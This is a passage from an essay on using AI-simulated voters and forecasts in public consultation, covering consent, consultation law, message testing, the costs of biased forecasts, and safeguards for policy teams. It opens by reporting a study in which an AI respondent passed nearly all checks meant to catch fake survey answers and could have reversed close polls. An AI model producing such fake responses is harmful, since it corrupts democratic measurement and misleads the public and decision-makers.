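AI can also corrupt surveys of real people. Digital Watch's *Poll manipulation by AI threatens democratic accuracy, according to a new study* reports that researchers at Dartmouth built an AI respondent that passed nearly all the checks meant to catch careless or fake answers. A few dozen such responses would have reversed the predicted winner in several major polls before the 2024 election, partly because those polls were close. If 510 people favour one candidate and 490 the other, 21 fake answers for the second candidate are enough to change the leader. A council can protect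 itself better than a national online panel can, for example by posting a single-use code to each address or by interviewing people in person.

### A prediction of consent is not consent

If a model could predict every resident's vote on the factory site without error, the council would know the result of the ballot, but nobody would have agreed to anything, even if most residents would have voted yes. In a real ballot, residents can change their minds on the last day or offer support in return for a lower building. Those who lose also know that the result came from their neighbours' votes rather than a model's prediction.

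The law often requires public bodies to hear from people directly, as in the notice-and-comment procedure for American regulations. When a public body in England consults people, courts expect it to do so while the plan can still change, to give them enough information and time to respond, and to take their answers into account. In Moseley v Haringey (2014), the UK Supreme Court ruled that a London borough had consulted unlawfully on reducing help with council tax because it had not told residents about the alternatives. Even a perfectly accurate simulation cannot satisfy duties like these, because it gives no real person any information or chance to reply.

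The strongest reply is that elected councils make most decisions without asking for everyone's consent. Voters elect councillors to exercise judgement, and a forecast can inform that judgement as a poll does. This argument is good when the council has the authority to decide and no duty to consult, but even then a forecast does not entitle the council to tell residents that they have approved the plan.

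Real consultation can also be poor or absent. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls watching four men from the same school settle a policy overnight in Downing Street. Even a mediocre simulation might have helped them. Gilbert argues that policies usually fail because nobody asked the right questions, especially of the people who had to carry them out.

In her main example, however, the government had heard from people who understood the problem and went ahead anyway. In 2014, Britain's Ministry of Justice launched a £3.7 billion reform, without a pilot, that moved much of the probation service to private companies. Probation staff had objected, and a parliamentary committee warned in 2016 that the payment system could not work. The number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million. Simulated probation officers would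 probably have had no more influence than the real ones.

### Changing the message instead of the policy

When a council expects opposition, it can change the plan or change how it describes the plan. Simulation makes rewording much easier, because a council can use a model to test fifty versions of a leaflet in an afternoon. In Echo's trial, clearer wording about when employers would receive money might have addressed the business owner's concern, but rewording could not have resolved the question about what happens after three years. GovTech Singapore itself distinguishes between changing the wording and changing the plan, and says that officers may need to pass some issues to their superiors.

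A team that relies on language models will also get better help with persuading people than with finding out what is wrong with its plan. In the study by Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-4 was good at predicting which texts would change average opinion most. But when models predicted the points people would raise about American regulations, most of the predictions did not match any point that people had raised.

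Simulated voters can also mislead campaigns about what persuades people. In the Ipsos trial, statements by local candidates led four of the five personas to prefer a party they had not preferred before, according to Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*. The experiment gave the personas those statements, but many real voters never read them. A campaign that took the result literally would put too much effort into its candidates' statements.

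Novelli and colleagues would ban three uses of voter simulation, however accurate it is: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, refining messages meant to keep certain groups from voting, and testing disinformation on personas to improve it. They also worry about parties choosing policies mainly because a simulation predicts those policies will be popular.

Officials can fairly argue that clear wording serves the public. People who misunderstand a benefit may not claim it, and better pictures would have fixed the British poster without any change to the health advice. Rewording becomes a problem when people object to the policy itself and the new text only makes them less likely to notice what they would dislike.

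### When a biased forecast is worth having

Whether a cheap forecast helps depends on what the council does when the forecast predicts that an idea would lose. Suppose a city has 100 ideas for projects like the factory site, and 20 of them would win a ballot. Each winning project is worth $200,000 to the city. A survey costs $20,000 and, for simplicity, always correctly shows whether an idea would win. The forecasts cost almost nothing.

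The city can survey all 100 ideas or only those that a model predicts will win. Model A predicts a win for 16 of the 20 winners and 16 of the 80 losers. Model B predicts a win for only 6 of the winners and 8 of the losers.

| | Ideas surveyed | Winners found | Cost of surveys | Value of projects | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 100 | 20 | $2.00 million | $4.00 million | $2.00 million |
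| Model A | 32 | 16 | $0.64 million | $3.20 million | $2.56 million |
| Model B | 14 | 6 | $0.28 million | $1.20 million | $0.92 million |

Using Model A benefits the city, because the city saves more on surveys than it loses in missed projects, but using Model B is worse than having no forecast. Yet the two models are almost equally accurate, with 80 and 78 correct predictions out of 100. The city would not see the difference in its survey results either, since 50% of the ideas that Model A predicts will win turn out to be winners, compared with 43% for Model B.

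The difference is in the ideas that the city drops. A survey is worth paying for when the chance of finding a winner, multiplied by the value of the project, exceeds the cost:

chance of winning > $20,000 ÷ $200,000 = 10%

Of the 68 ideas that Model A rejects, 4 (6%) would have won, so the city is right not to survey them. Of the 86 that Model B rejects, 14 (16%) would have won, so the city should have surveyed them too. A city that knew Model B's forecasts were too low could survey the ideas it rejects and lose nothing, so the harm comes from treating those rejections as final. The threshold for surveying an idea also falls as the stakes rise. For a project worth $2 million, it is 1%, and very few forecasts are good enough to justify dropping an idea at that threshold.

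The factory site is a single plan with a 50% chance of winning. If Model A has the same error rates here, an unfavourable forecast lowers that chance to 20%. This is still above 10%, so the council should run the survey whatever the forecast. A list of possible objections could still improve the survey's questions.

These sums include only the value of projects to the city as a whole, so the table would show no loss from a forecast that predicted the vote correctly but was wrong about why the neighbours objected.

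### Checks for a policy team

Surveying some of the rejected ideas is the only direct way to find good ones that the model wrongly rejected. If the city surveyed 20 of them at random, it would find about three winners among Model B's rejections, enough to pay for the surveys. With Model A, it would find about one, and the surveys would cost roughly $165,000 more than they brought in. A city that could not afford this could survey fewer ideas each year and combine the results.

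Several of the other checks below are based on safeguards that Novelli and colleagues recommend, such as having one team order a simulation and another interpret it. They also recommend an outside audit for high-stakes uses.

| Risk | Check | Reason not to rely on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped proposals never reach a vote | Survey a random sample of the rejected ideas | Winners are more common among them than the cost of a survey justifies |
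| Trying models until one agrees | Fix the models, prompts and decision rule in advance, keep every run and report the full range | Reasonable versions fall on both sides of 50% |
| Errors about small groups | Interview members of the groups most affected, and correct each group's figure separately, for example with prediction-powered inference | The group's real answers differ enough to change the plan |
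| Fake polls in the sources | List the polls that the model used, ask for the individual responses behind them, and rerun the forecast without each poll | The result depends on a poll that nobody can verify |
| Treating a prediction as consent | Ask a lawyer which decisions require consultation, and label simulated answers as simulated in every document | The forecast would take the place of a required consultation or a promised vote |
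| Changing the message instead of the policy | Record whether each objection led to a change in the plan, the wording or neither, then show the new version to people who raised it | They still object once they understand the plan |
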